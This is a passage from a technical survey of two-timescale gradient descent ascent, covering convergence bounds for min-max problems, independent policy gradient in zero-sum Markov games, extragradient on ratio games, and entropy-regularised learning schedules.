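| Concave | Noisy | $\epsilon^6$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\epsilon^{-8}$ |

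Halving the target error thus takes 4 times as much computation in the best case and 256 times as much in the worst. If the payoff itself has corners, as it does when a network uses ReLU activations, the bounds become $\epsilon^{-6}$ (up to logarithmic factors) for strongly concave payoffs and $\epsilon^{-8}$ for concave ones, with or without noise.

The concave bound is very loose for matching pennies. Column's policy meets a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.2$ when $|x|\le0.1$, and the cycle calculation gave a necessary ratio of about 100. Inserting $\ell = 1$, $L = 1$ and $D = 2$ into the step sizes of Lin and colleagues gives a ratio of about ten million. Their ratio is larger because their step sizes must work for every payoff in the class, including ones far less regular than $xy$.

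The guarantee is an average-iterate one and covers only $x_t$, so $y_t$ may still be moving a great deal while $x_t$ is nearly stationary. Lin and colleagues point out that this is why their theorem does not contradict the known failures of GDA in convex-concave problems. For such problems they propose a second run with the learning rates swapped, as Daskalakis and colleagues do. Near-stationarity is also weaker than optimality when $\Phi$ is not convex, because a stationary point need not be a minimum.

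The experiments are modest in scale. In robust logistic regression on six standard datasets, two-timescale GDA converged faster than a nested method. The learning-rate ratios tested were 10, 100 and 1,000. In a toy GAN that learns a one-dimensional bell curve with a linear generator, the noisy two-timescale method beat Adam and RMSprop, two widely used algorithms that adapt their step sizes. The two-timescale method did worse than both when the generator was a small neural network with five hidden neurons.

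### How large the ratio has to be

Li and colleagues had shown that a ratio of order $\kappa$ is enough near a solution, while the global proof of Lin and colleagues uses $\kappa^2$. For a while it was unclear whether the larger figure reflected the problem or only the proof. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, settles this for a somewhat wider class of payoffs. Instead of strong concavity, Ha assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality,

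$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_y f(x,y)\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,\big(\Phi(x) - f(x,y)\big),$$

which means that the maximiser's gradient is small only when its payoff is close to the best available. A payoff can satisfy this without being concave.

For this class, Ha proves that GDA with exact gradients can fail to find a stationary point at all if the ratio is of smaller order than $\kappa^2$. Larger ratios only add steps. One of the hard examples contains a long corridor in which $\Phi$ falls at a constant slope. The slow player covers less of it per step as the ratio grows, so the number of steps rises in proportion to the ratio. Noise adds a separate cost, because errors in $y$ leak into $x$ and stay there. With the best fixed ratio and any non-increasing step sizes, the total is of order

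$$\frac{\kappa^2\ell\Delta_\Phi}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{\kappa^4\ell\Delta_\Phi\sigma^2}{\epsilon^4},$$

which matches the known upper bounds. A modified method, Smoothed-AGDA, needs only $\kappa$ and $\kappa^2$ in place of $\kappa^2$ and $\kappa^4$, up to logarithmic factors. Plain two-timescale GDA is therefore a slow method for these problems even when its learning rates are chosen perfectly.

The payoff of a Markov game is generally not concave in the fast player's policy either. To extend the argument to these games, Daskalakis and colleagues had to replace concavity with gradient domination, a condition under which a small gradient implies that a player is close to its best response.

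## Independent policy gradient in two-player zero-sum Markov games

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that two players who learn separately, each from its own record of play, can find equilibrium policies in a zero-sum Markov game. Their proof uses gradient domination in place of concavity, and was the first for independent policy gradient in these games to bound the number of episodes. The proof requires one player to learn much faster than the other.

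### What each player observes

At the start of each episode, Column (the minimiser, with parameters $x$) and Row (the maximiser, with parameters $y$) independently fix their policies. They then play until the game stops, which happens after each step with probability at least $\zeta$, the analogue of $1-\gamma$ in a discounted game. Each player sees the states, its own actions and the rewards, which lie between $-1$ and $1$. Neither sees the other's actions or knows the transition probabilities.

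Each player may store only a constant number of past episodes and parameter vectors. Without this limit, the players could use their moves to learn and store the whole game, then solve it privately. Daskalakis and colleagues admit that the limit is hard to state precisely, but policy gradient meets any sensible version of it because each player stores only one parameter vector.

Anne Condon's 1990 results gave reason to doubt that independent learning could work. She showed that, in games where only one player acts in each state and rewards arrive only at the end, play can cycle if both players repeatedly switch to the actions that currently look best, or if both compute full best responses in every round. Play does converge if one player improves its policy step by step while the other best-responds, and two-timescale learning is a gradual version of this scheme.

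After each episode, both players estimate their own gradients with REINFORCE and take one step of simultaneous GDA, Column with step size $\eta_x$ and Row with step size $\eta_y$. They use the direct parameterisation with some uniform exploration, which limits the noise in the estimates. With $A$ actions and an exploration rate $\xi_x$, Column plays

$$\pi_x(a\mid s) = (1-\xi_x)\,x_{s,a} + \frac{\xi_x}{A}.$$

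No action then has probability below $\xi_x/A$, and the variance of the gradient estimate is at most $24A^2/(\xi_x\zeta^4)$. The fourth power of $\zeta$ appears because long episodes have both larger total rewards and more terms in the sum. With two actions, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\xi_x = 0.1$, the variance bound is about ten million, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3,100. The true gradient has length at most $\sqrt{A}/\zeta^2$, which is about 141 in this example.

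### States that play rarely reaches

In the changed two-state game of the introductory section, where Row's second action at A moves play to B, the gradient could be zero at a poor policy because Row never visited B. The minimax mismatch coefficient measures how badly a game can suffer from this problem:

$$C_{\mathcal G} = \max(C_1, C_2), \qquad C_1 = \max_{\pi_2}\;\min_{\pi_1\in B(\pi_2)}\; m(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

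Here $m(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is the mismatch ratio when Column plays $\pi_1$ and Row plays $\pi_2$. It is the largest value, over all states, of the share of time that play spends in a state divided by the probability that play starts there. The set $B(\pi_2)$ contains Column's best responses to $\pi_2$, and if there are several, the definition uses the one with the smallest ratio. The term $C_2$ is the same quantity with the players' roles exchanged. The coefficient is the worst case over all policies of either player.

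In the changed game, the coefficient is infinite if play always starts at A, because some best responses visit B. If play starts at A or B with equal probability, the coefficient is at most 2, because the fraction of time spent in either state is at most 1, which is twice its starting probability.

Earlier analyses often used a stricter condition, concentrability, which bounds the ratio for every pair of policies. Daskalakis and colleagues show the difference with a five-state game. In state 1 the players' actions jointly choose one of the other four states, and play then returns to state 1. Play reaches state 3 only if both players choose the action that is worse for them. If the game never starts in state 3, concentrability fails, but the mismatch coefficient stays finite because it covers only pairs in which one player is best-responding, and that player avoids state 3.

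### The theorem and its step sizes

Let $\epsilon$ be the target accuracy, and let $\asymp$ mean equal up to factors that do not depend on $\epsilon$. Daskalakis and colleagues choose

$$\eta_x \asymp \epsilon^{10.5}, \qquad \eta_y \asymp \epsilon^{6}, \qquad \xi_x \asymp \epsilon, \qquad \xi_y \asymp \epsilon^2,$$

and prove that after $N$ episodes, where $N$ is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, $C_{\mathcal G}$, $1/\zeta$ and the numbers of states and actions,

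$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}\,\Phi(x^{(i)}) \;\le\; V^* + \epsilon .$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is Column's parameters in episode $i$, $\Phi(x)$ is again the payoff that a best-responding opponent gets against Column, and $V^*$ is the value of the game. Column's policies therefore fall short of the value by at most $\epsilon$ on average against an opponent who knows them.

For $\epsilon = 0.1$, with every other factor set to one, the slow step is about $3\times10^{-11}$ and the fast step is $10^{-6}$, a ratio of about 30,000. In matching pennies, a ratio of 100 was enough to keep Column's policy within 0.1 of the value. Part of the difference comes from noise in sampled gradients, but most of it is there because the step sizes must work for every game.

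### Why a small gradient means a good policy

Take Row's side. Let $\pi'$ be a best response to Column's current policy. Let $n'(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$ when Row plays $\pi'$, and $n(s)$ the number under Row's current policy. The advantage of an action is what Row gains by playing it once in state $s$ and then returning to its current policy. The performance difference lemma, a standard identity in reinforcement learning, expresses the whole gap in payoff as a sum over states:

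$$V_\rho(x,\pi') - V_\rho(x,y) = \sum_s n'(s)\,\big(\text{average advantage of } \pi' \text{ in } s\big).$$

This formula uses the visits of the best response, but Row's gradient depends on the visits of its current policy. The two can differ by a factor of at most $C_{\mathcal G}/\zeta$. Play visits a state at least as often as it starts there, so $n(s)\ge\rho(s)$. Episodes last at most $1/\zeta$ steps on average, so $n'(s)$ is at most $1/\zeta$ times the share of time spent in $s$. After replacing $n'$ by $n$, the sum is at most the gain that the gradient predicts for the best change of policy. The result, with a small correction for exploration, is

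$$\max_{\pi_2}V_\rho(x,\pi_2) - V_\rho(x,y) \;\le\; C_{\mathcal G}\left(\frac{1}{\zeta}\max_{\bar y}\,\langle\nabla_y V_\rho(x,y),\,\bar y-y\rangle + \frac{2\xi_y}{\zeta^3}\right).$$

The same bound holds for Column with the signs reversed, so this is a two-sided gradient domination condition. If a player cannot improve by following the gradient, no other policy would be much better, even though the payoff is not concave or convex.

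For example, at the flat point of the changed two-state game, Row stays at A and plays the wrong action at B. When play starts at either state with equal probability, Row visits B 0.5 times per episode on average. The right action there has an advantage of 2, so the gain estimated from the gradient is $0.5\times2=1$. The best response visits B five times on average and gains $5\times 2=10$. Its share of time in each state equals that state's starting probability, so its mismatch ratio is 1. With $\zeta=0.1$ and no exploration, the bound is also 10.

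Gradient domination is weaker than the PŁ inequality. In matching pennies, Row's payoff falls short of its best by $|x|-xy$. The largest first-order gain available to Row is exactly this size, so gradient domination holds. The PŁ inequality would require $\tfrac12x^2$ to be at least a fixed multiple of $|x|-xy$, which fails as $x$ approaches zero.

### How the fast player stays close to a best response

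The theorem for Markov games follows from a more general one about minimax problems. Let $f(x,y)$ have slopes of at most $L$ and gradients that change at a rate of at most $\ell$, with $x$ and $y$ in bounded convex sets. Suppose also that

$$\max_{\|\bar y-y\|\le1}\langle \nabla_yf(x,y),\bar y-y\rangle \ge \mu_y\Big(\max_{y'}f(x,y')-f(x,y)\Big),$$

and that $x$ satisfies the mirror-image condition with a constant $\mu_x$. In a Markov game both constants are $\zeta/C_{\mathcal G}$. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that two-timescale GDA with noisy gradients, $\eta_x\asymp\epsilon^8$ and $\eta_y\asymp\epsilon^4$ brings the average of $\Phi(x_t)-\min\Phi$ below $\epsilon$. This takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-10}$ steps.

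The slow player's half of the proof is nearly the same as in the analysis by Lin and colleagues. Let $\Phi_{\rm env}$ be the Moreau envelope of $\Phi$, and let $\Delta_t$ again be the fast player's loss from not best-responding. If $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the slow player's gradient estimate, one step gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi_{\rm env}(x_t) \le \mathbb{E}\,\Phi_{\rm env}(x_{t-1}) - \frac{\eta_x}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\Phi_{\rm env}(x_{t-1})\|^2 + 2\eta_x\ell\,\mathbb{E}\Delta_{t-1} + \eta_x^2\ell(L^2+\sigma_x^2).$$

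This argument does not require the payoff to be concave in $y$. Summing the inequality over $T$ steps bounds the average squared gradient of the envelope by terms of order $1/(\eta_xT)$, the average of $\Delta_t$, and $\eta_x$. For this bound to bring the gradient down to $\epsilon$, the fast player's average loss must be of order $\epsilon^2$.

Lin and colleagues needed concavity to bound that loss. They compared $y_t$ with a single best response $y^*$ over a block of steps. The gradient of a concave function always points partly towards $y^*$, so the distance from $y_t$ to $y^*$ shrinks whenever there is much left to gain. Gradient domination guarantees only that some direction offers an improvement, and that direction may lead away from $y^*$, so the distance is no longer a reliable measure of progress.

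Daskalakis and colleagues measure progress by payoff instead, with the potential

$$\psi_t(y) = \max_{y'}\big\{f(x_t,y') - \ell\,\|y'-y\|^2\big\},$$

the best payoff available near $y$ after a penalty for distance. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the length of its gradient at $y_t$. An ascent step raises the potential by about $\tfrac12\eta_y\Gamma_t^2$, less an error of order $\eta_y^2$ from noise and overshooting. The slow player's move can lower it, but by no more than $L$ times the distance moved, which is of order $\eta_x$. The potential can only change by a bounded amount over the whole run, because $f$ has bounded slopes on bounded sets. The fast player therefore cannot keep making large gains forever, and the average of $\Gamma_t$ is at most of order

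$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta_yT}}+\sqrt{\frac{\eta_x}{\eta_y}}+\sqrt{\eta_y}.$$

Gradient domination turns this into a bound on the fast player's loss, $\Delta_t\le(1+L/2\ell)\,\Gamma_t/\mu_y$. So the fast player's payoff is close to that of a best response at most steps, although its policy may be far from any particular best response.

Each of the three terms must be at most $\epsilon^2$, so $\eta_y$ and $\eta_x/\eta_y$ must both be of order $\epsilon^4$, which makes $\eta_x$ of order $\epsilon^8$. The slow player's term $1/(\eta_xT)$ must also be at most $\epsilon^2$, so $T$ is of order $\epsilon^{-10}$. Under concavity, noise adds an error proportional to $\eta_y$ instead of $\sqrt{\eta_y}$, so the fast player can take steps of order $\epsilon^2$. The ratio $\eta_y/\eta_x$ is of order $\epsilon^{-4}$ in both analyses, but without concavity both step sizes are smaller by a factor of $\epsilon^2$.

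### From a stationary point to an equilibrium policy

The result of Lin and colleagues ends at a nearly stationary point of $\Phi$, which may be a poor solution. Gradient domination on the slow player's side rules this out. At a point where $\Phi$ is differentiable, let $y$ be a best response to $x$. The gradient of $\Phi$ is then $\nabla_xf(x,y)$. If it is small, Column has little to gain against this fixed $y$, so $\Phi(x)=f(x,y)$ is close to $\min_{x'}f(x',y)$. That minimum cannot exceed $\min\Phi$, because holding $y$ fixed can only help Column. So $\Phi(x)$ is close to its global minimum. Daskalakis and colleagues extend the inequality to the corners of $\Phi$ by continuity and obtain

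$$\Phi(x)-\min\Phi \;\le\; \Big(\frac1{\mu_x}+\frac{L}{2\ell}\Big)\,\|\nabla\Phi_{\rm env}(x)\|,$$

again with a small correction for exploration.

The last step is to choose the exploration rates. More exploration makes the gradients less noisy but moves the policies further from the ones the players want. Column's exploration adds an error proportional to $\xi_x$, so $\xi_x$ can be of order $\epsilon$. Row's exploration adds to its loss $\Delta_t$, which must stay below $\epsilon^2$, so $\xi_y$ has to be of order $\epsilon^2$. The variances are then of order $\epsilon^{-1}$ for Column and $\epsilon^{-2}$ for Row. Row must divide its step size by its variance, which reduces the step size from order $\epsilon^4$ to $\epsilon^6$. Column must divide its step size by Row's variance and by its own standard deviation, which reduces it from order $\epsilon^8$ to $\epsilon^{10.5}$. The number of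 episodes is of order $1/(\epsilon^2\eta_x)$, or $\epsilon^{-12.5}$.

| Payoff, with noisy gradients | Fast step | Slow step | Ratio | Ratio at $\epsilon=0.1$ | Gradient samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave in $y$ (Lin and colleagues) | $\epsilon^2$ | $\epsilon^6$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 | $\epsilon^{-8}$ |
| Gradient domination on both sides | $\epsilon^4$ | $\epsilon^8$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 | $\epsilon^{-10}$ |
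| Markov game with REINFORCE | $\epsilon^6$ | $\epsilon^{10.5}$ | $\epsilon^{-4.5}$ | about 30,000 | $\epsilon^{-12.5}$ |

In the concave row, $\epsilon$ measures how close the point is to being stationary, while in the other two rows it measures the slow player's shortfall in payoff, which is more useful.

### Limits of the guarantee

The main theorem states only that the number of episodes is polynomial. The appendix gives the polynomial. For $S$ states and at most $A$ actions per player, it is of order

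$$\zeta^{-48.5}\;\epsilon^{-12.5}\;C_{\mathcal G}^{17.5}\;S^{1.25}\;A^{10.75}.$$

In the original two-state game, with rewards scaled to lie between $-1$ and $1$ and both starting states equally likely, $C_{\mathcal G}=1$ and $\zeta=0.1$, so for $\epsilon=0.1$ the formula gives about $4\times10^{64}$ episodes. Halving $\zeta$, which doubles the expected length of an episode, multiplies the bound by about $4\times10^{14}$. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents and say that they can almost certainly be improved. The theorem proves that the number of episodes needed isn't exponential, but it isn't useful for choosing learning rates in practice.

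The guarantee also bounds only the average error over the iterates. A randomly chosen iterate has error above $2\epsilon$ with probability at most one half, and the final iterate could be one of these.

As in matching pennies, the guarantee covers only the slow player, so a guarantee for Row requires a second run with the speeds swapped. If the slow player's policy from each run guarantees a payoff within $\epsilon$ of the value of the game, the exploitability of the pair is at most $2\epsilon$.

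The players must also agree beforehand on which of them learns slowly. This takes little coordination, but it goes against the purpose of independent learning, in which an agent need not know who else is learning or how. Daskalakis and colleagues call a method strongly independent if it needs no such agreement, but their own method needs one. Methods that learn state values separately from policies can treat the two players alike.

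Another algorithm from 2020, Nash V-learning by Bai, Jin and Yu, needs far fewer episodes in a very similar setting and does not depend on $C_{\mathcal G}$. However, its policies depend on the history of play, whereas those from two-timescale policy gradient depend only on the current state.

### Extragradient and the ratio game

A natural candidate for a strongly independent method is extragradient, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then uses that gradient to move from the original point:

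$$z_{t+1/2}=\mathcal P\big(z_t-\eta F(z_t)\big),\qquad z_{t+1}=\mathcal P\big(z_t-\eta F(z_{t+1/2})\big).$$

Here $z=(x,y)$ and $F=(\nabla_xf,\,-\nabla_yf)$, so both players use the same step size $\eta$. In unbounded matching pennies, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1-\eta^2+\eta^4}$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance halves about every 139 steps, while simultaneous GDA doubles it over the same number of steps.

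Daskalakis and colleagues asked whether this carries over to Markov games, and tested it on von Neumann's ratio game. This game has a single state, and its payoff $V$ is the expected reward per round, $\langle x,Ry\rangle$, divided by the probability of stopping, $\langle x,Sy\rangle$. They knew of no algorithm with a last-iterate guarantee even for this game with exact gradients.

The usual tool for proving that extragradient converges is the Minty condition. It requires a point $z^*$ such that

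$$\langle F(z),z-z^*\rangle\ge0\quad\text{for every } z .$$

This means that a very small gradient step never takes the players further from $z^*$, wherever they are. Ratio games can violate it. One of the examples has

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0.1\\-0.1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.3\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where the minimiser chooses the row of the matrix and the maximiser the column. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the minimiser and the maximiser play their first actions. Then

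$$V=\frac{0.1(p-q)-pq}{1-0.7p},$$

and the only equilibrium is $p=q=0$, with value 0. At $p=q=1$ the minimiser collects $-1$ per round for $1/0.3$ rounds on average. The gradient pushes $p$ up, away from the equilibrium, with strength 10.8, and pushes $q$ down, towards it, with strength only 3.7. The Minty expression is $-10.8+3.7=-7.1$. No other choice of $z^*$ works either, because a point that satisfies the condition must be an equilibrium.

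This game is not hard to solve, despite the failure. The derivative of $V$ with respect to $q$, $-(0.1+p)/(1-0.7p)$, is negative everywhere, so the maximiser moves steadily towards $q=0$. The derivative with respect to $p$ has the sign of $0.1-1.07q$, so once $q$ falls below about 0.09, the minimiser also turns back towards the equilibrium. In the experiment, extragradient with a step size of 0.01 converged from $p=q=1$.

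The other example, which Daskalakis and colleagues found by random search, is harder:

| Minimiser's action | Maximiser's action | Reward | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| First | Second | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second | First | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Second | Second | −0.3 | 0.4 |

The game's equilibrium is mixed, at about $p=0.95$ and $q=0.05$, and the Minty condition fails arbitrarily close to it. Both second derivatives $V_{pp}$ and $V_{qq}$ are zero there, so near the equilibrium the payoff behaves like matching pennies and the gradient steps circle around it. The leading terms of the Minty expression cancel, so its sign depends on smaller terms that can be positive or negative. Extragradient still converged, but slowly and with oscillations. In the update linearised at the equilibrium, the error halves only about every 10,000 steps at a step size of 0.01.

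Random games with several states gave similar results. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore posed the open problem of whether extragradient with a constant learning rate has last-iterate convergence in the ratio game for any fixed $\zeta>0$. A positive answer would be a first step towards a strongly independent method for Markov games.

### Later work on the open problem

The question appears to be still open, though later results cover neighbouring cases. Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, relaxed the Minty condition to

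$$\langle F(z),z-z^*\rangle\ge-\frac{w}{2}\|F(z)\|^2 ,$$

which allows a violation wherever the gradient is large. Some ratio games meet this weak Minty condition without meeting the original one. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a variant of extragradient with a longer trial step converges under the weak condition, but only when the variables are unconstrained. Probabilities are constrained, so the proof does not apply to the ratio game.

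Böhm (2022), in *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions*, obtained similar guarantees for a method that needs one new gradient per step instead of two. These guarantees require $w<1/L_F$, where $L_F$ bounds how fast $F$ changes. Böhm also ran several methods of this family on the harder ratio game, and all of them converged even though the estimated $w$ was more than ten times $L_F$, far outside the range the theory allows. The weak Minty condition therefore doesn't seem to explain why these methods work here. The guarantees also concern the best iterate, and Böhm lists last-iterate rates under the weak condition as an open question.

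Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller*, come closer for games in which only one player's actions affect the transitions. The easier ratio game is of this type, because the maximiser has no influence on when play stops. Their idea is to divide the gradient of the controlling player in each state by the expected number of visits to that state. Play in the ratio game lasts $1/(1-0.7p)$ rounds on average, all in the same state, so this multiplies the minimiser's gradient by $1-0.7p$, the current probability of stopping. At $p=q=1$ the minimiser's push away from the equilibrium shrinks from 10.8 to 3.2, which is less than the maximiser's push of 3.7 towards it. The rescaled Minty expression is

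$$\frac{0.1(p+q)-0.07pq}{1-0.7p},$$

which is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium.

With this rescaling, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that optimistic gradient descent finds an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium within $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ iterations. This method is similar to extragradient but reuses the previous gradient for its trial step. Both players use step sizes of the same order, so neither has to learn slowly. The result also extends to some games with more than two players. However, it guarantees only that some iterate is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, not that the last one is. It also requires the controlling player to estimate how often play visits each state, and it does not cover a constant learning rate.

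The harder ratio game is outside its scope because both players affect when play stops. A suitable rescaling factor still exists in such games, but the players would need to know the equilibrium to compute it, since it depends on how often play would visit each state if one player switched to its equilibrium policy while the others kept their current ones. With a single controller, the factor splits into a part that depends on the current policy and a part that depends on the equilibrium, and the players need only the first.

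## Adding an entropy bonus to obtain last-iterate convergence

Daskalakis and colleagues bound the average error over a run, and in matching pennies the iterates do keep cycling. To stop the cycling, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, give each player a bonus for acting randomly. They run two-timescale GDA on this easier game and shrink the bonus as training goes on. If the equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, the last iterate then approaches a solution of the original game at an explicit rate. Their maximiser learns slowly, so in this section Row is the slow player and Column the fast one.

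### A bonus for acting randomly

The entropy of a distribution, $-\sum_a p_a\log p_a$, is zero for a pure action and largest for the uniform distribution. Zeng and colleagues add it to the rewards of both players, with a weight $\tau$. If $\pi$ is Row's policy and $\phi$ is Column's, Row's regularised value is

$$V_\tau = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t,b_t)-\tau\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\tau\log\phi(b_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

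On average, the bonus adds $\tau$ times the entropy of Row's policy to Row's payoff and subtracts $\tau$ times the entropy of Column's policy, so the game is still zero-sum.

In matching pennies, let Column and Row play their first actions with probabilities $(1+x)/2$ and $(1+y)/2$. With the entropy bonus, the payoff becomes $xy+\tau h(y)-\tau h(x)$, where $h(z)$ is the entropy of a coin with probabilities $(1\pm z)/2$. The second derivative of $h$ is $-1/(1-z^2)$, which is at most $-1$, so each player's problem now has a curvature of at least $\tau$. Row's best response is now $y=\tanh(x/\tau)$, which no longer jumps as $x$ changes. With $\tau=0.1$, Row answers $x=0.02$ with $y=0.20$ and $x=0.2$ with $y=0.96$, whereas without the bonus it would answer both with $y=1$.

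The equilibrium is still $(0,0)$, but simultaneous GDA can now converge to it. Near that point, each step with a common step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2}$. With $\tau=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the distance halves about every 730 steps. Without the bonus, the players would not converge at any ratio of learning rates.

The cost is that the bonus usually moves the equilibrium. Matching pennies hides this because its equilibrium is already uniform, but state B of the earlier two-state game shows it. In a regularised matrix game each action has a probability proportional to $\exp(\text{expected payoff}/\tau)$, with Column's payoffs negated, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) sets out. Economists know the solution as the quantal response equilibrium. At B it satisfies

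$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{4-6q}{\tau},\qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{6p-3}{\tau},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are Row's and Column's probabilities of their first actions.

| Weight $\tau$ | Row's $p$ | Column's $q$ | Exploitability in one play of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.504 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.578 | 0.614 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.511 | 0.666 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.667 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 |

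A large entropy bonus pulls both policies towards the uniform policy. At moderate weights, Row's policy moves away from uniform because Row's first action earns more when Column mixes more evenly.

*Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2023) shows that, in any game, a nearly exact solution of the regularised game is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the original if the entropy weight $\tau$ is at most $\frac{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}{2(\log|A|+\log|B|)}$, where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the two players' action counts. With two actions each, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this bound is about 0.0036.

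### Why the smallest probability matters

Zeng and colleagues use softmax policies, whose gradients shrink for actions that the policy rarely takes. The bonus does not remove this problem. In matching pennies, let $u=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be Row's log-odds. The derivative of Row's regularised payoff with respect to $u$ is

$$p(1-p)\,(2x-\tau u).$$

Suppose $x=0.2$ and $\tau=0.1$, so Row's best response is $p=0.98$. At $p=0.5$, Row falls 0.13 short of its best payoff and the derivative is 0.1. At $p=0.01$, the shortfall is three times as large, at 0.39, but the derivative is only 0.0085, about a twelfth of its value at $p=0.5$.

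The general condition has the same feature. Write $\theta$ for Row's parameters, $\psi$ for Column's, $S$ for the number of states and $\rho_{\min}$ for the smallest starting probability of any state, which must be positive. Zeng and colleagues prove that

$$\|\nabla_\theta V_\tau\|^2\ge\frac{2(1-\gamma)\tau\rho_{\min}^2}{S}\Big(\min_{s,a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big)^2\Big(\max_{\pi'}V_\tau(\pi',\phi_\psi)-V_\tau(\pi_\theta,\phi_\psi)\Big),$$

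and the mirror image for Column. This resembles the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, but the factor in front of the shortfall is not constant. It shrinks with $\tau$ and with the square of the smallest action probability. If a policy drifts towards a pure action, the inequality becomes useless.

### Tracking both players at a fixed weight

For a fixed $\tau$, both policies start uniform and the players alternate:

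$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\nabla_\theta V_\tau(\theta_k,\psi_k),\qquad \psi_{k+1}=\psi_k-\beta\nabla_\psi V_\tau(\theta_{k+1},\psi_k),$$

with $\alpha$ much smaller than $\beta$. Let $g_\tau(\theta)=\min_\psi V_\tau(\theta,\psi)$ be the payoff that Row's policy guarantees, and let $V_\tau^*$ be the value of the regularised game. The proof follows two errors:

$$\delta^R_k=V_\tau^*-g_\tau(\theta_k),\qquad \delta^C_k=V_\tau(\theta_k,\psi_k)-g_\tau(\theta_k).$$

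The first is Row's shortfall against a best-responding opponent. The second is what Column loses by not best-responding to Row's current policy.

Row follows the gradient against the actual Column, which differs by some vector $e_k$ from the gradient $\nabla g_\tau$ against a best-responding one. Zeng and colleagues show that

$$\delta^R_{k+1}\le\delta^R_k+\frac{\alpha}{2}\big(\|e_k\|^2-\|\nabla g_\tau\|^2\big).$$

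Column's error shrinks by a fraction proportional to $\beta\tau$ at each step, but Row's movement can add as much as $\frac{3\alpha}{2}\|\nabla_\theta V_\tau\|^2$ to it. Neither error is certain to fall on its own, so the proof combines them into a Lyapunov function, $3\delta^R_k+\delta^C_k$, which falls at every step. The weight of 3 on Row's error ensures that Row's progress outweighs the error it adds to Column's. The terms in $\|\nabla g_\tau\|^2$ sum to $-\frac18\alpha\|\nabla g_\tau\|^2$ with this weight, whereas equal weights would give $+\frac78\alpha\|\nabla g_\tau\|^2$. Any weight on Row's error above 2.75 makes the sum negative.

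What remains is $\frac{19}{2}\alpha\|e_k\|^2$, which is at most a multiple of $\alpha\,\delta^C_k/\tau$. Column's own improvement must absorb it, so $\beta\tau$ has to exceed a multiple of $\alpha/\tau$. The learning-rate ratio $\beta/\alpha$ must therefore be at least of order $1/\tau^2$. Under this condition,

$$3\delta^R_k+\delta^C_k\le\Big(1-\frac{(1-\gamma)\alpha\tau\rho_{\min}^2c^2}{32S}\Big)^k\,(3\delta^R_0+\delta^C_0),$$

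where $c$ is a lower bound on every action probability in the regularised equilibrium.

The constant $c$ bounds the equilibrium's probabilities from below, but the gradient condition depends on the current policies, so the proof uses induction to show that they stay near the regularised equilibrium. If the combined error starts below $C_1\tau$, with $C_1=\rho_{\min}c^2/(64\log2)$, both policies are close enough to this equilibrium that all their probabilities exceed about $0.6c$. The gradient condition then has a usable constant, so the error falls and the policies stay close for the next step. A large initial entropy weight makes it possible to meet the starting condition because it brings the regularised equilibrium close to the uniform starting policies.

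### Two schedules for removing the bonus

The first algorithm cuts the weight in stages:

1. Choose $\tau_0$ large enough to meet the starting condition.
2. Run the alternating updates at the current weight until the combined error has halved.
3. Multiply the weight by a constant slightly below 1, adjust the step sizes, and return to step 2 with the current policies.

Each cut to the entropy weight $\tau$ must be small enough that the old policies still meet the starting condition for the new weight. Once $\tau$ is below 1, the ratio condition requires $\alpha$ to be of order $\tau^2$. The error then shrinks by a fraction of order $\alpha\tau$, or $\tau^3$, per step, so a stage takes of order $\tau^{-3}$ steps. The last stages take most of the steps, and the total number of steps for a target error $\epsilon$ is of order $\epsilon^{-3}$.

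The second algorithm has no inner loop. At each step $k$, Row takes one gradient step, Column takes one against Row's new policy, and the weight decreases:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha_0}{(k+h)^{2/3}},\qquad \beta_k=\beta_0,\qquad \tau_k=\frac{\tau_0}{(k+h)^{1/3}}.$$

The exponents follow from the same trade-off. The error can shrink by a fraction of order $\tau_k^3$ per step, and the weight must not fall faster than that. A weight proportional to $k^{-1/3}$ falls by a fraction of about $1/(3k)$ per step, which is also of order $\tau_k^3$. If the weight fell faster, the policies could not keep up with it, and if it fell more slowly, there would be more bias than necessary.

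### What the last iterate satisfies

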